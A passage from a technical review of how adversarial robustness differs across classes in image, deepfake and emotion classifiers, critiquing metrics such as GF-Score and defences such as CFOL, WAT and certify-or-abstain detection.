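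Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in six measures of group differences, including the gap and the ratio of best to worst. For the variance they give an exact formula. If $\sigma_k$ is the standard error for class $k$, the expected variance of the measured accuracies is

$$\text{true variance}+\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\sigma_k^2$$

An evaluator can therefore estimate the second term and subtract it. In the example with 50 items per emotion, the measured variance is 384 squared points and the correction is 42, so chance explains only about a ninth of the variance. Surprise, the next weakest emotion after fear, has an interval of 22% to 48%, and fear's interval lies just below it.

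Evaluators often put an interval around such a measure using the bootstrap, which redraws the test items at random many times and recomputes the measure each time. These intervals can be badly wrong because redrawing noisy results adds a second layer of noise. When Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 items in 100 groups with the same true accuracy, the 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance never contained the correct value of zero. After they corrected for both layers of noise, between 93% and 99.7% of the intervals contained the true value in their four scenarios.

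A simpler remedy is to pick the weakest class on one half of the test set and measure its accuracy on the other half. The second measurement is free of the selection effect, although the class picked may not be the weakest overall.

### GF-Score

Attacking every class at several budgets takes a lot of computation. *GF-Score*, from April 2026, proposes to measure class differences without any attack. It builds on an earlier method by Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, which gives each item a local score based on the classifier's confidence:

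$$g(x)=\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\,\max\left(p_y-\max_{j\ne y}p_j,\ 0\right)$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. A misclassified item scores 0, and the highest possible score is about 1.25. A fearful recording with the earlier example's probabilities of 50% for fear and 30% for surprise scores about 0.25. Both papers interpret the score as a lower bound on the Euclidean size of the smallest change that would alter the label.

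The GREAT Score of a classifier is the average of $g$ over all items. *GF-Score* takes the average $\Omega_k$ within each class instead. Because each item belongs to exactly one class, the class averages combine exactly into the overall one:

$$\Omega=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}\,\Omega_k$$

where $N$ is the total number of items. *GF-Score* then summarises the class averages with four measures. Two are the range between the highest and lowest $\Omega_k$ and their Gini coefficient. The third is the lowest $\Omega_k$, and the fourth is a penalised score, the mean minus half the range.

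The experiments covered 22 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. Seventeen were for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. "Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and "dog" in the other four. "Automobile" was the strongest in ten. These results agree with those of Tian and colleagues' attacks.

*GF-Score* also concludes that more robust models tend to treat classes less equally. That depends on the measure, as three of the CIFAR-10 models show:

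| Model | Mean | Range | Gini | Weakest class | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustin WRN, extra data | 0.526 | 0.319 | 0.105 | 0.335 | 0.366 |
| Augustin2020 | 0.488 | 0.435 | 0.142 | 0.218 | 0.271 |
| Wu2020 | 0.105 | 0.111 | 0.194 | 0.047 | 0.049 |

Wu2020 has the smallest range of all 17 models because all its scores are low. *GF-Score* calls it the most fair, but its weakest class scores only a seventh as much as the first model's weakest class, and its Gini coefficient is higher than the first model's. Across the 17 models, the range tends to rise with the mean score, while the Gini coefficient tends to fall.

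Some of the ranges are also too small to measure reliably. With 1,000 items per class, the error in a range could be as large as 0.138 according to *GF-Score*'s formula, and three models have ranges smaller than that. The formula is conservative, so the actual errors are probably smaller.

### Is the local score really a bound?

A more basic problem is that the score $g$ depends on the temperature, a number $T$ by which developers can divide a classifier's logits before turning them into probabilities. The temperature affects the classifier's confidence but not its labels, so changing it can't make any item harder to attack. Yet a temperature of 0.1 raises the fearful recording's score from 0.25 to 1.24.

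As the temperature falls, the score of every correctly classified item approaches the maximum of 1.25. A classifier with 95% clean accuracy would then average about 1.19, even if a change of size 0.1 could fool it on every image. The average therefore can't be a guaranteed lower bound for every classifier, contrary to Li and colleagues' theorem. In their proof, they limit the effect of changing a generator's random input and then appear to apply the same limit to changes in the finished image, which doesn't follow.

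Li and colleagues' experiments are consistent with a bound, but they aren't a hard test of it. For 20 generated images and one model, the local score was below the size of the change that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed. The average score was also below the average attack size for all 17 CIFAR-10 models. However, they selected only models with some robustness to attack, which excluded the ones most likely to violate the bound.

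It is safer to treat the GREAT Score as a measure of confidence that often goes along with robustness. Even then, it is unreliable for comparing models. Gowal2020 has slightly higher robust accuracy on RobustBench than Augustin2020 (74.5% against 72.9%), but its uncalibrated GREAT Score is less than a quarter of Augustin2020's. The score's ranking of classes within one model is more credible, at least where attacks confirm it.

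Li and colleagues tested six online services that guess a person's gender. For all six, the average score was lower for generated faces with glasses than for those without. They checked the scores on one service, DeepFace, with an attack that used 100 queries per image, and the results were encouraging. Robust accuracy was 65.8% with glasses and 89.0% without, and the scores for old and young faces also matched the attack results.

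### What an average, a generator and clean accuracy leave out

A class's average bound doesn't guarantee anything about individual items, even where the local bounds are valid. In a class with an average bound of 0.3, every item may have a bound of 0.3, or half may have a bound of 0.6 and the other half a bound of 0. An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can't fool the model on any item in the first case but may fool it on half of them in the second. For each class, an evaluator should report the share of items whose bound exceeds the attacker's budget.

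Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, found the same weakness in a better-established kind of certificate. In randomized smoothing, the radius within which an item's label can't change depends on $p_A$, the share of the item's noisy copies that get the most common label. Raising $p_A$ from 99% to 99.9% on an easy item adds as much to the average radius as raising it from 0% to 76% on a hard one. They also found that training methods meant to improve robustness under smoothing had raised the average partly by neglecting hard items.

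They also prove that a classifier that always gives the same answer can have an arbitrarily large average radius. The GREAT Score has an upper limit, but it can still rank such a classifier above a more accurate one. On equal numbers of real and fake images, a detector that labels everything "real" with complete confidence averages about 0.63, while one that labels every image correctly with 70% confidence averages only 0.50. *GF-Score* reports each class separately, which reveals the problem because the first detector scores zero on fakes.

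A bound on Euclidean distance is also a poor match for the usual pixel budget. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that a certificate for one way of measuring changes may not cover attacks measured in another. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx1.74$$

This distance is more than the maximum score of 1.25, so even a perfect score wouldn't rule out a standard PGD attack. For a 256 by 256 pixel colour image, the distance is about 13.9.

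The method's reliance on generated data causes further problems. Li and colleagues use a generator to produce test images of each class, so they can test a system without access to private data. But if the generator produces unconvincing cats, a low score for cats may be due to the generator rather than the system being tested. Li and colleagues also assume that classes have clear and distinct labels, which is often untrue of emotions. A generator asked for a frightened face may produce one that most people would call surprised. For a deepfake detector, the method can supply only the fake images in the test set.

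*GF-Score* tries many temperatures and keeps the one that makes the ranking of models by score best match their ranking by clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, this raised the rank correlation with RobustBench's measured robustness from 0.66 to 0.87. Li and colleagues had reached 0.90 by calibrating with the Carlini–Wagner attack. Calibrating with clean accuracy requires no attack, but it assumes that more accurate models are more robust. Among Dong and colleagues' facial expression classifiers, the least accurate was by far the most robust under the attacks they ran. The method also needs several models to rank, so it can't calibrate a single detector.

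### Looking for the easiest failures

A canary audit is meant to find the items that are easiest to attack, which an average hides. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) borrows the idea from privacy tests, in which auditors plant examples in the training data to see what can be learned about them from the model.

Their audit begins with a reference model trained on the original data. For each training image, they calculate the margin $m$, the logit of the correct label minus that of the runner-up, and estimate how much of it would remain after an attack:

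$$s(x)=m(x)-\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1$$

The second term is the most that changing each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ could reduce the margin if the network were linear. The images with the lowest scores become the canaries. Jung and Szyller replace each canary's label with the runner-up class, so a cat might be labelled "dog", and train a new model with the same defence. They then keep the canaries for which the new model predicts the replacement label, and use PGD to try to make it predict the original label instead.

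With 500 canaries in CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, three kinds of adversarial training gave these results:

| Defence | Ordinary attack success | Canaries that took the false label | Of these, restored | Restored, share of all canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (Mądry and colleagues) | 36.8% | 337 | 307 (91.1%) | 61% |
| MART | 35.5% | 403 | 357 (88.6%) | 71% |
| TRADES | 38.7% | 490 | 315 (64.3%) | 63% |

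Jung and Szyller conclude that the audit reveals weaknesses, and differences between defences, that standard tests miss. But most of the difference between standard training and TRADES comes from the denominator. TRADES made nearly all the canaries take their false labels, including some that PGD then couldn't restore. As a share of all 500 canaries, the two results are almost the same.

The comparison with the ordinary attack is also uneven, because the audit corrects wrong answers while the ordinary attack causes them. Jung and Szyller ran a control with 500 similar training images that kept their correct labels. The standard model still gave 119 of them the runner-up label, and PGD restored the correct label for 118 of those. Fragile items therefore exist without planted canaries, and planting canaries makes the model give more of them the false label from which the audit starts.

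The audit needs far more access than an ordinary test, because the auditor must have the model's parameters, training data and training procedure, and be able to change some labels and retrain. An outsider testing a commercial detector couldn't do this. One training run of the standard defence took about 80 minutes on a single high-end processor, and the reference model adds another run. The audit also examines a retrained copy of the model, and in the standard case the copy's clean accuracy was 81.2% instead of 84.2%.

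Jung and Szyller don't break their results down by class. To compare classes, an auditor could plant the same number of canaries in each and report how many the model gave the false label and how many PGD restored. An auditor who can't retrain the model can still look for easy failures by recording the smallest change that flips the model's prediction on each test item. They can then report, for each class, the size of change needed to flip the most fragile 10% of items.

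### Two model reporting tables

The numbers in both tables are invented. The first table is for an image detector whose operator set the threshold on separate data to give 1% false alarms. The attacker knows the detector's parameters, can change each pixel by at most 1/255, and tries to get fakes classified as "real" and real images as "fake". An item counts as correct under attack only if it is still classified correctly under every attack tried.

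| Category | Items | Correct, no attack | Correct, attacked | Robust accuracy (95% interval) | Attack success on items correct before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 1,000 | 985 | 910 | 91% (89–93%) | 75 of 985 (8%) |
| All fakes | 1,000 | 878 | 432 | 43% (40–46%) | 446 of 878 (51%) |
| Fakes, generator A | 400 | 380 | 300 | 75% (71–79%) | 80 of 380 (21%) |
| Fakes, generator B | 400 | 348 | 120 | 30% (26–35%) | 228 of 348 (66%) |
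| Fakes, generator C | 200 | 150 | 12 | 6% (3–10%) | 138 of 150 (92%) |

The worst-class robust accuracy is 43%, but an attacker who can choose the generator would get 94% of fakes past this detector. A fuller report would repeat the table at other budgets and for an attacker without access to the detector's parameters.

The table for an emotion classifier uses the earlier example. It should also state the attacker's knowledge and budget, the number of speakers or faces, and how the dataset's creators assigned the labels. The last column shows the highest entry in each row of the targeted matrix, and the report should include the full matrix elsewhere.

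| Emotion | Items | Correct, no attack | Correct, attacked | Robust accuracy (95% interval) | Easiest wrong label to reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 50 | 46 | 31 | 62% (48–74%) | Neutral, 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Neutral | 50 | 43 | 25 | 50% (37–63%) | Happy, 11 of 43 (26%) |
| Angry | 50 | 41 | 22 | 44% (31–58%) | Neutral, 13 of 41 (32%) |
| Surprise | 50 | 39 | 17 | 34% (22–48%) | Fear, 15 of 39 (38%) |
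| Fear | 50 | 30 | 5 | 10% (4–21%) | Surprise, 24 of 30 (80%) |

For a system that predicts valence and arousal, the average error before and after the attack would replace the columns of correct answers, and the table would still have one row per emotion.

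## Which defences protect the weakest class?

Two training methods from 2023 each raised the robust accuracy of the weakest class in CIFAR-10 by more than eight percentage points, while lowering the average by one to three. Their developers tested them on classifiers of ordinary photographs, not on deepfake detectors or emotion classifiers. The main study of adversarial training on deepfake detectors counts errors on real and fake images together, so its results don't show which class the training protects.

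### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues defined it, looks for the lowest average loss after an attack:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

The inner maximum represents an attacker looking for the change $\delta$, within the allowed set $S$, that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum represents a developer choosing parameters that make that loss as small as possible. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training alternates between the two problems. PGD attacks a batch of examples, a training step updates the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked versions, and PGD then attacks the next batch using the new parameters.

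The formula covers only changes within $S$. It also averages over all examples, so it doesn't guarantee robustness for any particular class. Suppose one classifier has a loss of 0.5 on nine classes and 2.0 on the tenth, while another has a loss of 0.7 on all ten. The first has a lower average loss, 0.65, so it scores better on the adversarial training objective despite its weak class.

### Adversarial training on deepfake detectors

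*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* tests adversarial training against attackers who may not have the defender's model or data. DUMB stands for dataset source, model architecture and class balance, which can each differ between attacker and defender. The study varies the first two and keeps class balance the same for both.

It covers five detectors trained on FaceForensics++. Xception, UCF and RECCE look for flaws in the pixels, while SPSL and SRM rely on frequency patterns. The three attacks are FGSM, a four-step version of PGD, and FPBA, which was designed to disturb both pixels and frequencies. All could change each pixel by up to 9/255. The test images came from FaceForensics++ and from Celeb-DF v2, a collection of face swaps made with a different technique. The attacks fooled the undefended detectors this often:

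| Test images and attacker's model | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++, same architecture | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| FaceForensics++, other architecture | 89.8% | 56.5% | 59.9% |
| Celeb-DF, same architecture | 65.1% | 48.4% | 45.5% |
| Celeb-DF, other architecture | 66.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% |

PGD still succeeded two-thirds of the time when both the architecture and the dataset differed. However, only the test images came from a different dataset, Celeb-DF. The attacker's models were trained on FaceForensics++, as the target was. When the architecture is the same, the attacker's model is therefore the undefended target itself. PGD normally succeeds almost every time with that much access, but in this case it succeeded only 65.1% of the time, and the study doesn't explain why.

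The success rates also count every attacked image that a detector misclassifies, even if it got the image wrong before the attack. The detectors had an average AUC of only 0.80 on unaltered Celeb-DF images, so some of the counted successes are errors they had already made without the attack.

For the defence, the researchers retrained each detector from scratch on 80% ordinary and 20% attacked images. They compared eleven ways of choosing the attacked images. The next table gives the success rates for six of them, averaged over detectors and attacks:

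| Attacked images used in training | FaceForensics++, same architecture | FaceForensics++, other architecture | Celeb-DF, same architecture | Celeb-DF, other architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| FGSM | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| PGD | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| PGD, from several architectures | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| FPBA | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
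| All three attacks | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three, from several architectures | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Adversarial training helped a great deal on FaceForensics++. However, the researchers computed the attacks on the undefended detectors, so the 1.1% figure is not a white-box result. An attacker with access to a retrained detector would compute a new attack on it.

The detectors mostly learned to resist the particular attack they had trained on. After FGSM training, FGSM fooled them at most 1.4% of the time, but PGD still fooled four of the five more than half the time.

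On Celeb-DF, training with FGSM raised the attack success rate from 53% to 66.1% with the same architecture, and training with all three attacks raised it to 59.1%. The researchers also trained the detectors on two attacks and tested them with the third. On Celeb-DF, the third attack always succeeded more often than it had against the undefended detectors. For example, FPBA's success rate rose from 45.5% to 64.1%. The researchers suggest that the detectors overfit to the attacked images they trained on.

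Testing only unaltered images would miss the problem, because FGSM training raised the AUC on unaltered Celeb-DF images from 0.80 to 0.83. The study's summary measure can also mislead. For PGD training on Celeb-DF with the same architecture, the study reports a positive "mitigation rate" of 10.3%, although the attacks' average success rate rose from 53% to 58.4%. This could happen if the mitigation rate is an average of relative changes calculated separately for each detector and attack.

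None of these figures separates misses from false alarms. On a test set with equal numbers of real and fake images, a detector that gave every image the same label would have an attack success rate of 50%, which is close to many of the Celeb-DF results. Adversarial training can also shift a detector's boundary towards one class, as in the earlier threshold example, so a lower overall attack success rate could come with a higher miss rate.

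### Training for the weakest class

Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023), in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, replace the average over all examples with the loss of the worst class:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_k\ \mathbb{E}_{x\,\text{from class}\,k}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,k)\right]$$

If classifiers are judged by their weakest class, one with a loss of 0.7 on every class beats one with a loss of 2.0 on its weakest. Ordinary adversarial training produced an average robust accuracy of 51% on CIFAR-10, but only 23% on the worst class. On CIFAR-100, the average was 28% and the worst class was at 0%.

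Their method, class focused online learning (CFOL), changes how often training uses each class. It first draws a class and then a random image from it. Classes with high losses come up more often:

$$q_k\propto\exp\left(\eta\sum_t\tilde L_k^t\right),\qquad p_k=\frac{1}{2K}+\frac{q_k}{2}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of drawing class $k$, $K$ is the number of classes and $\eta$ sets how quickly the probabilities change. (The published update has a minus sign, which would favour the easy classes, but the learned probabilities that Pethick and colleagues plot are highest for the hardest ones.)

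Each step measures the loss of only one class, so the estimate $\tilde L_k^t$ divides that loss by $p_k$ and is zero for all other classes. If a class has a 5% chance of being drawn and a loss of 0.8, its estimate is 16 in 5% of steps and 0 in the rest, which averages 0.8. Without this correction, a rarely drawn class would look easier than it is. The first half of $p_k$ keeps every class in training. With ten classes, each supplies between 5% and 55% of the images.

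Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, weight the losses instead of changing how often each class appears. After every pass through the training data, they measure each class's loss under attack on separate validation images and set its weight to

$$w_k=\frac{\exp\left(\eta\sum_t L_k^{val,t}\right)}{\sum_j\exp\left(\eta\sum_t L_j^{val,t}\right)}$$

Validation images are useful here because a network can have a low loss on training images it has memorised. The method also treats the average over all classes as an extra class with its own weight, so that training doesn't neglect the average.

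The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. The first two rows come from one experiment and the last three from another, so the two sets aren't directly comparable. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack. Cost-sensitive learning is the reweighting method Benz and colleagues had proposed earlier.

| Training | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy |
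|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.4% | 23.5% |
| CFOL | 50.1% | 32.0% |
| TRADES | 48.6% | 21.7% |
| WAT | 46.0% | 30.1% |
| Cost-sensitive learning | 40.3% | 29.2% |

CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so CFOL got 85 more images right in the worst class and 124 fewer over all ten classes. WAT got 84 more right in the worst class and 260 fewer overall. On clean images, CFOL raised average accuracy slightly and worst-class accuracy from 63.3% to 68.3%.

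A similar method that gives more weight to difficult images, whatever their class, left worst-class robust accuracy at 23.7%. So the benefit seems to come from targeting classes rather than difficult images.

Targeting the weakest class more strongly has diminishing returns. When Li and Liu raised $\eta$ from 0.05 to 0.1, worst-class accuracy rose by two points and the average fell by one. When they raised it further to 0.5, worst-class accuracy rose by one point and the average fell by two. In another test, they raised the weight of the weakest class by hand. Up to a weight of 0.15, its accuracy improved and the average barely fell, but beyond that both fell.

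Li and Liu compare methods by subtracting the relative loss in average accuracy from the relative gain in worst-class accuracy. WAT scores 0.33 on CIFAR-10 by this measure. But a rival method scored 0.90 under one attack on CIFAR-100, where it raised worst-class accuracy from 1% to 2%, or one more image classified correctly out of 100. Reporting worst-class and average accuracy separately is safer.

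For a deepfake detector with two classes, CFOL would let the share of fakes in training vary between 25% and 75%. An operator can already trade misses against false alarms without retraining, by moving the detection threshold. These methods might be more useful if the developer treated each generator as a class, so that training spent more time on the generators whose fakes the detector most often misses. That could reduce an attacker's gain from choosing one of those generators, but only if it was in the training data.

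### Certified accuracy for the weakest class

A better attack could still lower the robust accuracies above. The guaranteed radius from randomized smoothing doesn't have this problem. If the noise added to each copy of the image has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the radius, measured as a Euclidean distance, is

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

$p_A$ is a cautiously low estimate of the share of copies that get the most common label, and $p_B$ is a cautiously high estimate of the share that get the second most common label. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each share into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=84\%$ and $p_B=16\%$, the radius is about 0.25. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and whose radius is at least a given value.

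Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, add a penalty based on the confusion matrix, with the correct answers set to zero. For a detector with miss rate $m$ and false alarm rate $a$, that matrix is

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0&a\\m&0\end{pmatrix}$$

They describe the penalty as the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which here is $\sqrt{ma}$, where $m$ is the share of fakes missed and $a$ is the share of real images wrongly flagged. This would be a poor target, because a detector that missed every fake and had no false alarms would get a penalty of zero. In Hashmi and colleagues' test, UFD missed 99.9% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the real images, which gives an eigenvalue of only 0.16.

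The training procedure, however, uses the largest *singular value*, which for two classes is the larger of $m$ and $a$. For UFD, that is 0.999, the error rate of its worst class. With $K$ classes, the worst error rate is at most $\sqrt K$ times the largest singular value, so lowering that value limits the worst error. The penalty also depends on which classes the model confuses, so training can put more weight on cats mistaken for dogs than on cats mistaken for ships.

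Their clearest improvement on CIFAR-10 came with $\sigma$ and the radius both at 0.25. Worst-class certified accuracy rose from 32% to 42%, while the average stayed at 60%. In the same comparison, WAT reached 34% on the worst class and 59.2% on average.

These percentages come from only 50 test images per class, so the gain is five images. The 95% intervals are roughly 21–46% before and 29–56% after. In several other settings, the method beat the next-best method by one image. Jin and colleagues also tested it on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They chose the worst class using the original model and measured that same class after retraining. Its accuracy improved, but another class may have become the weakest.

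The guarantee covers only small changes. An attacker who changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it about seven times as far as the guaranteed radius of 0.25.

### Better detectors without attacked examples

*On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a defence that needs no attacked images for training. It mainly targets an attack that Abdullah and colleagues published in 2024. The attack retrains the image generator until its output fools a substitute classifier and matches a prompt such as "a smiling face", rather than adding noise to a finished fake. Seven recent detectors correctly classified between 49% and 82% of the images in a test set made this way.

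The defence adds up to three kinds of evidence to an existing detector. One is the noise that remains when a program removes the visible content of an image. Another comes from cutting the image into patches, shuffling them and rotating them, which destroys the scene but keeps the fine texture. The third is a set of statistics on the image's frequencies: the mean, the variance, the skewness (how lopsided the values are) and the kurtosis, which measures how often extreme values occur:

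$$\text{kurtosis}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(v-\mu)^4\right]}{\sigma^4}$$

Two sets of values can have the same mean and variance but very different kurtosis. If half the values are +1 and half are −1, the mean is 0, the variance is 1 and the kurtosis is 1. If 96% of the values are 0 and the rest are split equally between +5 and −5, the mean and variance are the same but the kurtosis is 25. Shahjahan and colleagues argue that generators leave rare spikes in the frequency spectrum, and that the attack makes the mean and variance look natural but doesn't remove the spikes.

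Adding all three kinds of evidence to D3 raised its accuracy on the test set from 81.9% to 97.15%. If half of the test images were fake, the resulting miss rate and false alarm rate were each at most 5.7%. On six other sets of related images, accuracy rose by 9 to 17 percentage points.

Part of this gain may come from the training data. The original D3 used its published weights, while the new version was retrained on images that included unattacked examples from the same family as the test images. The researchers also didn't train a version without the noise evidence, so it is unclear how much that evidence contributes.

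They also changed five older detectors, mostly by adding the frequency statistics. The attack computed with a CLIP-based substitute reduced the share of fakes caught by the most improved detector by 88% before the change and 10% after it. For the least improved detector, the reduction was 73% before and 59% after. They don't give the five detectors' false alarm rates. A detector can catch more attacked fakes by labelling more images fake, so these results don't show that both classes benefited.

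Shahjahan and colleagues ran one test with an attacker who knows about the new statistics, changing the attack so that the kurtosis of its fakes matched that of real images in each frequency band. This lowered the share of fakes caught by one of the six improved detectors by about 30%, compared with 10%, 17% and 28% for the three ordinary attacks. Shahjahan and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and they didn't try to defeat the noise and patch evidence at the same time. As with SHIELD for audio, most of the encouraging results come from attacks that weren't designed to defeat the defence.

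The defence also did little against ordinary perturbations. On the RAID images, the new D3's average precision, which measures how well it ranks fakes above real images, rose only from 0.857 to 0.873.

### Certifying some images and abstaining on the rest

Hashmi and colleagues propose a detector that either certifies an image as authentic or abstains, so it never labels an image fake. It is meant to certify an image only if no generator in a known set can reproduce it.

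A program first writes or looks up a caption for the image. The detector then runs each generator backwards to find an input that would produce the image, and runs it forwards again to rebuild it. Four measures compare the original with the result: PSNR for pixels, SSIM for structure, LPIPS for perceived difference and CLIP for meaning. The detector combines them into a score $a$, which should be low when the reconstruction is good:

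$$s=-0.018\,\mathrm{PSNR}+1.38\,\mathrm{SSIM}-4.06\,(1-\mathrm{LPIPS})+8.07\,\mathrm{CLIP}$$

$$a=\frac{1}{1+e^{0.9s}}$$

If the score reaches the threshold for every generator, the detector certifies the image. Otherwise it abstains and shows the reconstruction as evidence that someone could have generated the image.

Each generator has two thresholds. To set the *safety threshold*, the defender scores a collection of generated images and chooses the value that at most 1% of them reach. This limits how often the detector misses images from people who aren't trying to evade it. To set the stricter *security threshold*, the defender first raises the scores of the same images using PGD with a budget of 8/255. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the safety threshold is 0.0365 and the security threshold is 0.038.

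The drawback is that the detector certifies few real images. Hashmi and colleagues don't report this share at the 1% limit, but their averages suggest that it is low. A photograph with the real images' average values on all four measures would score about 0.022, and a generated image with the fakes' average values would score about 0.016. Both scores are well below the thresholds for generators from 2024, so the detector would abstain on both images.

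The score also measures more than reproducibility, because the researchers chose its weights to separate real images from fakes. The weight on perceived similarity came out negative, so a reconstruction that looks *less* like the original can make an image less likely to receive a certificate. This weakens the claim that each abstention comes with proof that a generator can reproduce the image.

### How far the 1% limit goes

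The limit applies to generators whose images the defender has used for calibration. The researchers' calibration set contains 1,000 fakes from five generators, including Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3. They also set thresholds for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, although the set contains no fakes from either. Sampling adds further uncertainty. If 10 of 1,000 fakes pass, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 1.8%.

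Repeated attempts also make a 1% chance per image less reassuring. If each fake has an independent 1% chance, an attacker who submits 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one certificate. When the researchers tested this strategy, none of 100 fakes passed. The highest score was 0.0148, and PGD raised it only to 0.0154. All 100 came from one prompt, for a man outside a pizza shop. The researchers note that images with many fine, overlapping objects are generally harder to reproduce, so an attacker would do better to generate a crowded scene.

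The security threshold covers only the attack used to set it. The researchers also tried 24 ordinary edits, such as cropping, compression and text overlays, and report that none pushed fakes past the threshold of 0.038. Strong random noise came close, with a score of 0.0366. The researchers give only one score for each edit, not the share of images that pass. If 0.0366 is an average, many noisy fakes may score above the threshold and receive a certificate.

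Neither threshold covers private generators, generators the attacker has retrained, or pictures assembled from several images. The researchers say a new type of attack requires a new calibration, and that nobody can list every possible edit in advance. They also propose revoking an image's certificate when a new generator can reproduce the image. Checking an image takes almost 12 seconds per generator on a single graphics processor, which is practical for a disputed photograph but not for every upload to a social network.

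Certifiable images are disappearing quickly. Of 3,000 images collected from Reddit, 1,116 would be certifiable at the threshold for a generator from 2022, but only between 55 and 79 would be at the threshold for each of four newer configurations.

The fall is large, but the comparison is indirect because the researchers reconstructed every image with Stable Diffusion 3 only, then applied five different thresholds to the same scores. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim in the paper's summary that a 2022 generator failed to reproduce 1,116 images. The search terms also included "AI art", so some of the images were probably AI-generated, and the counts don't show how many authentic images lost their certificates.

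### What each defence does for each class

| Defence | Misses | False alarms | Weakest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | Not reported for detectors |
| CFOL and WAT | Not tested on detectors | Not tested on detectors | Over 8 points more robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| Singular-value penalty | Not tested on detectors | Not tested on detectors | Up to 12 points more certified accuracy, from 50 images per class |
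| Frequency, noise and patch evidence | Fewer under known attacks | At most 5.7% for D3 on one balanced test; otherwise not reported | Fakes improved, but not compared with real images |
| Certify or abstain | Meant to be at most 1% for covered generators and attacks | No image labelled fake, but few real images certified | One limit per generator, none for types of scene |

Of these defences, only certification sets a limit on misses in advance. It also avoids accusations of forgery, although someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph could still cite an abstention, or even perturb a copy to cause one. CFOL and WAT have the strongest evidence of helping a weak class, but it concerns cats and other everyday subjects.

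Of the defences in the table, only adversarial training and closely related methods have been tried on emotion classifiers. Mousavi and colleagues' stability training made speech classifiers harder to fool, and adversarial training did the same for Hoedt and colleagues' music models. Neither study reports for which emotions robustness improved most.

Disputed labels may also make training for the worst class less effective on emotions than on CIFAR-10. If annotators often disagree about whether a face shows fear or surprise, the loss on "fear" will stay high no matter how well the classifier learns. CFOL and WAT would then give fear more weight, even though more training can't settle what the face expresses. Rare emotions are a further problem for WAT, which would set their weights from only a handful of validation recordings.
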